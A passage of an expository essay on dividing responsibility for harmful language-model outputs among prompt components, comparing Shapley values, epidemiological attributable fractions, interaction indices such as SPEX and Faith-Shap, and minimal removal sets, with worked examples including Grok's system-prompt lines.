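In 1995, Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed a way to divide disease among several risk factors. They imagined removing the factors from the population one after another. A factor's *sequential attributable fraction* is the further drop in disease from removing it after the factors before it, as a proportion of the original disease. Its *average attributable fraction* is the mean of these fractions over every possible order of removal.

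In the chatbot example, the line's sequential fraction is 9/12 if it is removed first and 3/12 if it is removed second, which average to 50%. The thread's fractions are 8/12 and 2/12, which average to 42%. These averages are the Shapley values, 6 and 5, divided by the 12 harmful answers. The remaining 8% is the one answer that needed neither component. Epidemiologists remove factors while Shapley adds players, but the results are the same because every order of removal is an order of addition in reverse. The formula for the average fraction in Ferguson and O'Connell's *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (2024) has the same factorial weights as Shapley's.

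Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, analyses a French study of 200 people with oesophageal cancer and 775 controls. If heavier drinking (40 grams of alcohol a day or more) is counted first, it accounts for 70.9% of the cases, and heavier smoking (10 grams of tobacco a day or more) accounts for a further 15.3%. If smoking is counted first, it accounts for 32.4% and drinking for a further 53.8%. Both orders total 86.2%, and averaging them gives 62.4% for drinking and 23.9% for smoking. Smoking's share more than doubles when it is counted first, but drinking has the larger share in both orders, so the ranking here doesn't depend on averaging.

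Epidemiologists also arrived at the argument from conditions. In *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016) cite a 1997 paper by Matthias Land and Gefeller for the result that average attributable fractions are the only method of allocating risk that satisfies several desirable criteria. Their example is chronic cough among 4,270 residents of Hordaland, a Norwegian county. Smoking, dust or gas at work, and urban or rural residence together accounted for 60.2% of it, which the average fractions divided into 35.0% for smoking, 12.5% for exposure at work and 12.7% for residence.

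Risk factors also affect one another, which the early calculations ignored. A better diet may lower blood pressure, so removing poor diet changes how much high blood pressure is left to remove. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, therefore defined the fractions causally. Let P(Y(0_S) = 1) be the probability of disease in a hypothetical population where nobody ever had the risk factors in S, and everything those factors influence has changed accordingly. The sequential fraction of factor j, after the removal of S, is

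[P(Y(0_S) = 1) − P(Y(0_{S ∪ j}) = 1)] / P(Y = 1)

Each term is the disease rate in a definite hypothetical population, so the fractions add up to the same joint fraction regardless of the order of removal.

They applied the definition to INTERSTROKE, a study of first strokes in 32 countries, using the patients with ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked vessel) and their matched controls. They assumed that the ten risk factors act in stages, with behaviour such as smoking and exercise affecting physiology such as blood pressure, and physiology affecting conditions such as diabetes. After fitting a statistical model for each factor, they simulated removing all ten in 10,000 randomly chosen orders, out of about 3.6 million possible.

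*Global and regional effects of potentially modifiable risk factors* (O'Donnell, Chin and colleagues, 2016) reported a separate fraction for each risk factor, using the full study of 13,447 stroke patients and 13,472 controls.

| Risk factor | Separate fraction, all strokes (%) | Average fraction, ischaemic strokes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 47.9 | 23.0 |
| Physical inactivity | 35.8 | 19.5 |
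| Blood lipids | 26.8 | 15.0 |
| Diet | 23.2 | 7.3 |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | 18.6 | 7.8 |
| Stress | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| Smoking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Heart conditions | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Alcohol | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Diabetes | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| All ten removed together | 90.7 | 88.6 |

The separate fractions add up to 200.9%, more than twice the 90.7% for all ten factors together. The average fractions add up to their joint figure of 88.6%, apart from rounding. The two analyses cover different strokes and use different models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and the averaging may not explain the whole fall in the figure for stress.

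The causal definition changed some of the shares. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated the analysis without the links between risk factors, the share for inactivity fell from 19.5% to 16.5%, because it no longer included the effect exercise has through blood pressure and waist size. The total stayed at 88.6%. They stress that the figures depend on the assumed causal diagram and on having measured every common cause. Causation may also run backwards, for instance if people drink less after being diagnosed with heart trouble.

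The same choice comes up with conversations. If an analyst deletes an early hostile turn but keeps the later turns unchanged, the test misses any harm the early turn did by provoking them. To include that harm, the analyst would have to rerun the conversation from the point of the deletion.

### Scoring the components of a prompt

With language models, the analyst can measure v(S) without assuming a causal diagram, but the model's answers vary from run to run, and the number of sets grows very quickly. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine both problems. They compare four ways to score the components and work out which of Shapley's conditions each one keeps when the model samples its answers at random. (They leave additivity out, because their method never combines games.)

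The plain variant follows the formula literally and queries the model again every time a set of components comes up. The cached variant stores the result for each set and reuses it. The sliding-window variant computes Shapley values within a small group of neighbouring components while keeping everything outside the group in place, then shifts the group by one component and averages the results. The last variant, leave-one-out, is the removal score. The final column below applies each variant's compute formula to a prompt with twelve components, such as Grok's eleven appended lines plus a thread, with one answer per run.

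| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Approximate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | yes | yes | 49,152 |
| Cached | yes | yes | yes | 4,096 |
| Sliding window of 3 | no | no | yes | 80 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 13 |

The plain variant loses efficiency because it measures "line only" twice. The value is added when the line goes in first and subtracted when the thread follows it, so the two cancel only if the measurements are equal. Suppose the analyst measures "line only" at 4 harmful answers per 100 the first time and at 6 the second. The line still scores (3 + 9)/2 = 6, but the thread scores (2 + 6)/2 = 4, and the sum is 10 instead of 11. Averaging more answers per measurement shrinks the gap but may not close it. Caching closes it by reusing the first measurement.

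Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use. This matters for harm scores because scores that sum exactly to the total look precise. Suppose the analyst samples 100 answers for each of the four prompts in the example and caches the four rates. The scores will sum exactly to the measured total. But the gap between the line's score and the thread's is the difference between the "line only" and "thread only" rates, which is 1 answer per 100 with a standard error of about 2.6. The analyst couldn't tell which component had the higher score. With 10,000 answers per prompt, the standard error would fall to about 0.26 answers per 100.

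The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player also depend on measured effects. For the null player, the entry means that a component will score zero *if* its measured effect is zero in every set. A component that truly does nothing will usually show small measured effects by chance, so it will get a small score. *llmSHAP* states this condition, but someone who reads only the table could miss it.

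The sliding window is attractive because it takes little compute, but it has a particular weakness with prompts because the system prompt comes at the start and the thread may be far below it. If one irrelevant sentence separates the line from the thread and the window size is two, the line and the thread never share a window, so each is tested only with the other in place. Their scores return to the removal scores of 9 and 8, and the interaction is counted twice again.

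Naudot and colleagues tested the variants by giving gpt-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asking for the most likely disease, treating each symptom as a component. They measured how closely each answer resembled the answer to the full list, so the test concerns changes in the text, not harm. The cached scores stayed closest to the plain ones, leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a window of three fell in between. Smaller windows weren't proportionally worse, which the researchers take as a reason to consider them. This result may depend on the prompts, since a window loses little when distant components barely interact.

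For longer prompts, even caching isn't enough, because thirty components have more than a billion subsets. The usual remedy is to sample, either by drawing random orders and averaging what each component adds, or by drawing random sets and fitting a formula to them. TokenSHAP, an earlier method that Naudot and colleagues discuss, uses random sampling to score individual tokens.

In a 2016 epidemiology paper, Ferguson and colleagues estimated that calculating exact average fractions for 25 genetic variants and 2,000 simulated people would take just over three years on a desktop computer. Sampling a thousand random orders took about two minutes, with an error generally below a tenth of a percentage point. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. For Grok's twelve components, sampling would save little, since a thousand orders involve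 up to 13,000 prompts, but only 4,096 of them can be distinct. With thirty components, a thousand orders need at most 31,000 of about a billion possible prompts.

KernelSHAP is the best-known method of the second kind. It fits a linear formula like the surrogate models of the first section, but weights the sets so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values. An equally weighted fit also gave 6 and 5 for the line and the thread, but equal weighting is guaranteed to match the Shapley values only when there are two components. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, ran KernelSHAP with 1,500 sampled sets per item and tested the results against efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition. The method meets these conditions in expectation, but the results deviated from them in every test, which the study attributes to measurement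 noise.

### What a score of 6 claims

The Shapley value's more careful defenders don't claim that it measures the true contribution of each part, though it is sometimes presented that way. *Shapley values an introductory example*, a forum explainer, says at the start that there is no mathematically "correct" way to assign credit, and recommends the rule for its common-sense properties. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that give each input a score and conclude that all of them rest on assumptions. An attribution is meaningful only relative to choices such as how to define a part's absence, and they want researchers to report those choices with the scores.

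On this view, "the line scores 6" is a true statement about the harm function. It means that the line adds an average of 6 harmful answers per 100 when the two orders of adding the components count equally. Calling those 6 answers the line's *share* of the harm is a convention, adopted because the shares add up to the total and like components get equal shares. The score doesn't predict the effect of deleting the line, which would prevent 9 harmful answers, or identify 6 particular answers that the line caused.

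Because the convention is explicit, people can change it openly. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, apply the rule to damage that several wrongdoers caused together, and argue that its conditions fit basic principles of tort law. They also use a weighted version, which can split a shared loss unequally. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, match this version to a two-step procedure in an American restatement of tort law, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. If someone gave the operator twice the weight of the thread's authors, the line would get 3 + 4 = 7 and the thread 2 + 2 = 4. The total would still be 11, and anyone who objected could see that the dispute was about the weights.

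The equal weighting of orders can be revised in the same way. In their 2016 paper, Ferguson and colleagues say that if the risk factors could be removed in only one known order, the correct division would be the sequential fractions for that order. If some orders are just more plausible than others, they suggest giving those more weight in the average. An operator that can delete its own line immediately, but can only hope that the threads become less hostile later, has a reason to put the line first and so attribute 9 of the 11 harmful answers to it.

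## The view that the combination should be scored, not its members

A weighted rule still assigns every shared answer to individual components. Another option is to leave the 6 shared answers undivided, so that the line gets 3, the thread gets 2, and the pair gets 6 in a separate row. Researchers who favour this think that scores for single components can misdescribe what a model did. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, but the two words have that effect only as a double negative.

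### Harsanyi dividends

The basic score for a combination is the *Harsanyi dividend*, named after the economist John Harsanyi. It is the part of v(S) that no smaller set inside S accounts for:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^{|S| − |T|} v(T)

where the sum runs over every set T inside S, including the empty set and S itself. In the running example there are four dividends.

| Set | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
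| neither (the background) | 1 | 1 |
| the line | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| the thread | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| the line and the thread | 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 | 6 |
| Total | | 12 |

Adding the dividends of all the sets inside S always gives back v(S). Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, state this for any function of sets, under the formula's mathematical name, the Möbius transform. The total is therefore exact, and nobody has to accept a condition about fairness to get it. (The proof for the Shapley value uses the same four pieces, but goes on to split the last one in half.)

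Dividends also distinguish two cases that the Shapley value scores alike. If the effect requires both the line and the thread, the pair gets 12 and each member gets 0. If either one alone produces the full effect, each gets 12 and the pair gets −12, because their effects overlap completely.

More than 6 answers may have needed both components, because redundancy can hide some of them, as it can in the cancer table.

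Dividends are also noisy. If the analyst samples 100 answers for each of the four prompts, the interaction of 6 has a standard error of about 4.3, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The dividend for a set of twelve components adds and subtracts 4,096 measured rates. If those rates are about equally noisy, its standard error is 64 times that of a single rate.

### Stopping at pairs

With n components there are 2^n dividends, so Grok's eleven appended lines plus a thread have 4,096, too many to read in practice. The usual remedy is to choose a maximum set size, called the *order*, and distribute the larger interactions among the remaining sets. There is more than one way to distribute them.

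In the earlier example of a line and two hostile posts, A and B, the harm score is 12 if the line is present with at least one post and 0 otherwise. The line and A together have a dividend of 12, as do the line and B. The set of all three has a dividend of −12, because adding the second post does not raise the score. An analyst who wants to report only single components and pairs has to divide that −12 among them.

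Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, divide the three-way interaction among the pairs. Their index leaves each set smaller than the chosen order with its own dividend and divides each larger interaction equally among the sets of that order it contains. Here each of the three pairs gets −4. Dhamdhere et al. call this "reductive", because a pair's score then includes interactions that involve more than the pair, but they accept this in exchange for a shorter explanation.

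In Faith-Shap, Tsai and colleagues instead choose the scores that most accurately predict the harm under partial prompts, given a particular weighting of those prompts. The predicted harm for a partial prompt is the sum of the scores of all the sets it contains, and the predictions for the full and empty prompts must be exact. The −12 then affects the scores of single components as well as pairs.

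| Set | Dividend | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| the line | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| post A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| post B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| the line and A | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| the line and B | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| A and B | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| all three | −12 | | |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Both indices preserve the four Shapley conditions, extended from single components to sets, so both columns add up to 12. An older index, the Shapley interaction index, fails the efficiency condition because it gives each pair half of a three-way interaction, so the three pairs together receive one and a half times the interaction. For partial prompts, Shapley–Taylor is exact for each component alone but off by 4 for every pair. For example, it implies 8 harmful answers for the line with post A, when the true number is 12. Faith-Shap is off by 2 for all six partial prompts. Its total squared error is half as large,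 but it assigns 2 harmful answers to a hostile post that produces none by itself.

The indices can give the same interaction opposite signs. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people working on a task that needs at least two. A group of two or more earns one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, to allow for friction. The score for a pair is −0.091 under Faith-Shap and +0.1 under Shapley–Taylor. Tsai and colleagues count the positive score against Shapley–Taylor, since every pair loses something to friction. But the interaction itself changes sign depending on how many others are present. It is +1.9 for two people working alone, because neither could earn anything without the other, −1.1 if one other person is already there, and −0.1 if more are. An average of those numbers can be positive or negative, depending on the weights.

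This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single interaction score for two prompt components, but it disappears when no interaction involves more components than the chosen order. Nothing then has to be folded into the scores, and both indices equal the dividends. For the line and the thread, both give 3, 2 and 6. A disagreement between the indices is therefore a sign that the analyst has set the order too low. Scoring components individually doesn't avoid disagreement either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six single-component methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

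### Finding the few interactions that matter

Limiting the order shortens the list but not always the computation, because the exact formulas for both indices still use every subset. Dhamdhere and colleagues avoided this by first picking a few influential words with a single-word method and then studying interactions among those. The first step may miss a component that acts only in combination.

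SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, searches for the large interactions directly. It works in three steps.

1. **Masking.** The researchers choose many subsets of the components, replace everything outside each subset with a neutral mask, run the model, and record a number for its output.
2. **Assuming sparsity.** They rewrite v as a sum of terms, one for each set of components, and assume that only a few of the terms are large.
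3. **Recovery.** They work out which terms are large, and how large, without listing all 2^n of them.

The second step uses Fourier terms rather than dividends. Each term is added or subtracted depending on whether an odd or even number of its components is present. In the running example, the average over the four prompts is 5. The line adds 3 when it is present and subtracts 3 when it is absent, and the thread does the same with 2.5. The pair adds 1.5 if both or neither are present and subtracts 1.5 if exactly one is. The full prompt gives 5 + 3 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 12, and the line alone gives 5 + 3 − 2.5 − 1.5 = 4. An analyst can convert these terms into dividends (the pair's is 4 × 1.5 = 6). Kang and colleagues prefer to search among Fourier terms because small measurement errors stay small there, while the Möbius transform can amplify them.

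The recovery step uses techniques from error-correcting codes, which repair garbled messages. Kang and colleagues choose the masks so that all the terms fall into 256 groups, and the measurements give only the total of each group. If few terms are large, many groups contain just one large term. To identify it, the researchers repeat the measurements with certain components switched from present to absent or the reverse. A term changes sign if an odd number of its components were switched, so the pattern of sign changes over many repetitions shows which components it contains. They then subtract the terms they have found, which often leaves a single large term in a group that had two, and repeat the process. They do this with three different groupings.

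To judge the result, they use *faithfulness*, the share of the variation in v over random subsets that the recovered formula predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ (predicted v − v)² / Σ (v − average v)²

For the line and the thread, the linear fit with coefficients of 6 and 5 has an R² of 0.87, and adding a term for the pair raises it to 1.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, using DistilBERT (a small classifier) and treating each word as a component, and on two sets of reading questions, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On inputs of up to about 1,000 components, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score components individually. In one of the question sets, HotpotQA, people have labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three labelled sentences.

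SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for an input of 100 components, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Butler and colleagues cut this roughly tenfold by using a regularity in the interactions. When a set of three components has a large term, the pairs inside it usually do too. On two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets made by removing one component from a top interaction were also top interactions. Decision trees are good at learning functions with this structure, so Butler and colleagues run the model on random subsets, fit a series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, and extract the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the full set of trees on the two tasks they checked.

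They tested the method on four tasks, using between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n model calls for an input of n components. The last column gives the range from the shortest inputs with the fewest calls to the longest inputs with the most.

| Task | Model | Components | Model calls per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 4,096–36,864 |
| Questions across several articles (HotpotQA) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64–128 sentences | 768–7,168 |
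| Questions that need counting or sums (DROP) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 256–512 words | 4,096–36,864 |
| Matching images to captions (MS-COCO) | CLIP-ViT-B/32 | 60–85 image patches and words | about 710–4,360 |

On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO, a linear fit that sets most scores to zero and is the kind ContextCite uses. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of calls grew, while the LASSO stopped improving, as one would expect if the LASSO was missing interactions.

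Butler and colleagues warn that the trees do worse when the interactions lack this nested structure. Two components cause no problem when the harm needs both of them or when either one is enough, because each component then has a Fourier term as large as the pair's. A harm that occurs with exactly one of the two is difficult, because then only the pair has a term.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fit trees, but compute the interaction scores from them faster. They can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add those as a correction. Across 54 datasets, their method, ProxySHAP, estimated the true interaction scores with lower error than ProxySPEX and the best earlier regression method, often by orders of magnitude. For CLIP, where the true scores are unknown, they deleted and inserted components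 in order of importance to see how the output changed. ProxySHAP also beat ProxySPEX on this test, on inputs of 60 to 72 components with 1,000 to 100,000 model calls.

The correction is less dependable. Its variance can grow as n^{k−1} for interactions among k components, and it often made the estimates worse in larger problems. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 components, which would include a prompt like Grok's.

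These results answer much of the objection that there are too many terms, because for these models and tasks, a few hundred terms out of an astronomical number predict the output well. But sparsity is an assumption, and Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail without it. Both teams also acknowledge that even a few hundred interactions are hard to read.

It is also less clear how well the methods would work on harm. The experiments with language models mostly measured the log-odds of a class or the probability of the original answer, which takes one pass through the model per prompt. Estimating a harm rate takes many sampled answers per prompt. For twelve components, the ProxySPEX recipe needs between 86 and 344 prompts rather than 4,096, but sampling 100 answers to each still means generating 8,600 to 34,400 answers. The choice of scale matters here too. In log-odds, the line's effect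 in the running example is 1.4, the thread's is 1.1, and the interaction is close to zero, at 0.07.

### Causal pie weights

Epidemiologists have arrived at nearly the same proposal. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, assign each case of a disease to a class of sufficient cause, not to an exposure. With two exposures there are four classes, and the share of each is its *causal pie weight*. If R is the disease rate in the whole population, R₁₁ the rate with both exposures, R₁₀ and R₀₁ the rates with one, R₀₀ the rate with neither, and p₁₁ the proportion of people with both, the weight of the interaction class is

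p₁₁ × (R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀) / R

The bracket is the Harsanyi dividend of the pair. If everyone has both exposures, the four weights are the dividends divided by the total. For the line and the thread, the weights are 8% for the background, 25% for the line alone, 17% for the thread alone and 50% for the two together.

Lee and Wu's main example is death from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, 52% of whom smoked and 19% of whom chewed betel quid, a stimulant made from areca nut. They attribute 19.7% of the deaths to smoking only, 18.5% to betel quid only, 27.1% to the interaction and 34.7% to neither. Ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, because it would prevent those attributed to the interaction as well as those attributed to betel quid only. Using only the 18.5% figure would underestimate the benefit by more than half.

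The number of classes grows here too. For oesophageal cancer, Lee and Wu start with five risk factors whose separate attributable fractions add up to 115.8%, and end with 32 classes that add up to 100%. They attribute about a third of the total to interactions. They assume that the risk factors occur independently and multiply one another's effects, and this assumption, rather than any measurement, determines the size of every interaction.

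Causal pie weights are shares of actual cases, which is a stronger claim than dividends require and needs stronger assumptions. One is that the absence of an exposure never helps cause the disease. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* (Lee, 2017) shows that without this assumption there are nine classes of sufficient cause but only four rates, so researchers can put bounds on the interactions but can't estimate them. In a study of 4,897 people, the interaction between high body mass and age over 40 accounted for somewhere between 15% and 100% of the risk of hypertension among people with both, and even the lower bound was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A prompt that contains a safety instruction breaks the assumption, because the instruction's absence helps cause some harmful answers.

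Lee and Wu also assume that no two classes of sufficient cause are completed in the same instant. That is reasonable for diseases that develop over years, but it makes little sense for a prompt, which the model reads in full before it answers. If the line and the thread are each enough to cause the harm, the formula gives 100% to the line, 100% to the thread and −100% to the pair. These numbers add up to 100% and, as dividends, describe the harm function correctly, but no class of answers can make up −100% of the total.

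### Choosing a component anyway

Deleting a pair requires deleting at least one of its members, and a pair can't be billed. Scoring combinations therefore only postpones the problem of how to divide the bill. Lee and Wu say that how the exposures share the weight of an interaction class "needs further study", but more study of the rates won't settle it, because even exact rates don't determine how to divide the 6.

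For predicting the effect of a deletion, the list of dividends is more helpful than a single score per component. Deleting any group of components reduces harm by the sum of the dividends of every set that contains at least one of them. For the line, that gives 3 + 6 = 9, its removal score. In the example with two hostile posts, deleting post A reduces harm by 12 − 12 = 0, while deleting both posts reduces it by 12 + 12 − 12 = 12. An operator could not work out either result from the Shapley values of 8 for the line and 2 for each post.

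Butler and colleagues test this use of interactions. For a given group size, they use the fitted formula to find the group of components whose removal should change the output most, then remove that group and run the model. Removing the groups that ProxySPEX picked changed the output over 20% more than removing those picked by single-component methods. The advantage depends on having enough data to estimate the interactions. With the same number of model calls, the original SPEX beat the LASSO only on the film reviews.

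Kang and colleagues give a case in which a combination of words seems to have caused a wrong answer. They told GPT-4o mini about a runaway trolley heading *away* from five people, and asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. Single-word scores attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle. The interaction is a better diagnosis, but masking any one of the four words would break it, and its score gives no reason to single out one of them.

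## The view that one should name what would have prevented the output

If masking any one of the four trolley words corrects the answer, someone who only wants a correct answer can mask whichever is easiest. Some researchers think that an analyst explaining a model's output should generally do the same kind of thing: name a set of components whose removal would have prevented the output, or list several such sets, without giving percentages.

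*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) argues for this view with the example of a refused loan. Suppose an applicant learns that income and loan amount scored as the two most important inputs. The applicant still can't tell from the scores whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even that would fail. The paper also compares two invented systems, one with redundant inputs and one with jointly needed inputs. Both have the same Shapley values, but reversing the decision takes two changes in the first and only one in the second.

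### From single removals to minimal sets

The *but-for test*, the traditional way to find what would have prevented an outcome, picks out a component if the harm would not have occurred without it. A removal score is a graded version of this test, so the test also fails under redundancy, where it picks out no component.

Insurers relied on this failure after the first Covid-19 lockdown in Britain. Many businesses' policies covered losses from a disease occurring within 25 miles. The insurers argued that local cases had caused no loss, because cases elsewhere would have led to the same national restrictions. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (Hamblen and Leggatt, 2021) and treated each case of the disease as a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions. The court also refused to weigh local cases against the rest, partly because the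 loss was indivisible.

Another way to repair the test is to apply it to sets. This requires a limit, such as 5 harmful answers per 100, above which the analyst says that the harm occurs. A *minimal removal set* is a set of components whose removal brings the harm score down to the limit or below, when removing only some of them would not. A *minimal sufficient set* is a set that takes the score above the limit by itself, when no smaller part of it does. It resembles one of Rothman and Greenland's pies, with the prompt components as slices. ("Minimal" means that no member is superfluous. A prompt can have one minimal removal set of one component and another of three.)

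In the example with a line and two hostile posts, the harm needs the line and at least one post. The minimal removal sets are therefore the line by itself and the two posts together, and the minimal sufficient sets are the line with post A and the line with post B. Each removal set contains at least one member of every sufficient set, because otherwise some sufficient set would survive the removal. Computer scientists call such a set a *hitting set*. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that the relation holds in both directions for explanations of machine-learning models, so a complete list of either kind of set determines the other. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the result to earlier work on diagnosing faulty systems. When components are removed by deleting their text, the relation holds as long as adding a component never makes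 a harmful prompt safe, so it can fail if one of the components is a safety instruction.

xAI's account of Grok leaves open which removal sets existed. Perhaps deleting any one of the three lines that the company named would have stopped the hateful posts, or perhaps all three had to go. An operator that wanted to keep as many of its lines as possible would need to know which.

The four rates in the running example (neither 1, line 4, thread 3, both 12) give three different answers, depending on the limit the operator sets on acceptable harm.

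| Harmful answers allowed per 100 | Minimal removal sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | the line; the thread | the line and the thread together |
| 3 | the line | the line |
| 2 | the line and the thread together | the line; the thread |

The first row looks like joint need and the last like redundancy. The thread does not appear in the middle row. So this view depends on a convention, as the Shapley value does, though an operator may well have a practical reason to choose a particular limit.

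A limit can also hide a large effect. In another example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a system acts when a score reaches 1, and the score is 22. The third input has the largest Shapley value, 10, but removing it never changes the decision, because the other two inputs are enough to reach 1. They conclude that a large Shapley value can mislead someone who wants to explain the decision. That's fair for a loan, which the bank either grants or refuses, but it's less convincing for harm, because a line that raises the rate of harmful outputs from 12 to 30 per 100 does damage even if 12 was already over the limit.

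### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each component a number based on how close it is to being decisive. Its *degree of responsibility* is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on that component. If the outcome already depends on it, k is 0 and the degree is 1. A component that isn't a cause gets 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters could have changed the result alone by switching, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second.

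The same calculation gives the line and the thread a degree of 1 each when the harm requires both. When either is enough, they get 1/2 each, because one must be removed before removing the other prevents the harm. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gets these results for a forest fire with two possible causes, lightning and an arsonist's match. In the example with two hostile posts, the line gets 1 and each post gets 1/2, for a total of 2. If removing a component never increases the harm, its degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal removal set that contains it.

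Halpern warns that the degree "does not act like probability at all", even though it lies between 0 and 1. A degree of 1/2 means that the analyst would have to remove one other component before removing this one made a difference, not that this one caused half of the harm. The degree is useful for distinguishing components that were jointly needed from redundant ones, but unsuitable for dividing a total among them.

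The measure is also coarse. Chockler and Halpern point out that someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election gets the same degree of responsibility, 1, as each of the hundred people on the winning side of a 100–99 election. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Halpern calls the definition naive and mentions alternatives, such as halving the degree for every additional change or giving some changes more weight.

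The result also depends on which changes count as possible. Halpern imagines two voters, controlling 8 votes and 3 votes, who both support Mr. B. If they must cast their votes as blocks, only the larger voter is a cause of the victory. If they can split their votes, the smaller voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a 4–4 split of the larger block would make the 3 votes decisive. Similarly, a prompt component can gain or lose responsibility depending on whether the analyst deletes a thread as a whole or post by post.

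### Searching for words to remove

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) look for minimal removal sets in real prompts. They sample many outputs, run a classifier over them and compute a score, such as the share that is toxic. If the score is over the limit, they mask each word in turn with underscores and sample again. Any word whose masking brings the score below the limit is an explanation by itself. They then try combinations of the remaining words, from smallest to largest, and skip any that contain an explanation already found.

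In their toxicity study, they ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each through two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. They took the prompts that most often led to toxic output and set the limit for toxic outputs at 5 in 100. One prompt was part of a sentence about the news site Breitbart calling on readers to fly the Confederate flag "high". LLaMA continued it with toxic text 9 times in 100. Masking the first word, "Under", reduced that to 0, masking "call" reduced it to 1, and masking either "published" or "high" reduced it to 2.

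This prompt therefore has at least five minimal removal sets (the fifth is the name "Bannon"), and most of them contain nothing a reader would call toxic. This was typical. The search stops after five sets or 60 seconds, and it found five for every LLaMA prompt and an average of 4.43 for OLMo. Nearly all were single words, but the search tries single words first and stops at five, so it would rarely reach longer sets.

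Some of these explanations may be noise. OLMo's toxicity rate for the same prompt was 6 in 100. If that were its true rate and masking a word did nothing, a fresh sample of 100 would still fall below the limit more than a quarter of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the words that reduced the count to 0 or 1. However, Goethals and colleagues selected the prompts for their high counts, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than the measured ones.

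Their study of political slant provides some evidence that the words matter in prompts other than those in which the search found them. They asked OLMo to write news stories from headlines and collected the twenty words that most consistently explained a right-leaning story. They then chose 100 new headlines in which those words were especially common. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time with the original headlines, 31.4% after synonyms replaced the twenty words, and 38.3% with random headlines. Replacing other words in the same headlines would be necessary to show how much of the fall came from rewording itself.

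The search takes a lot of computation when the smallest removal set is large. With Grok's eleven lines and a thread, showing that removing up to three components never prevents the output takes 298 edited prompts, or 29,800 answers at 100 per prompt. A complete list of sufficient sets would avoid the need to test every removal, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Modern solvers can often find it in practice, and with language models, sampling the answers usually takes more computation than this step.

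Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take much less work. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests this on decisions about income, house prices and heart disease. The models usually proposed a change that would have reversed their decision, but it was the smallest such change only 2.89% of the time. When the prompt explicitly asked for the smallest change, no model found it more than 32% of the time.

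### Replaying whole conversations

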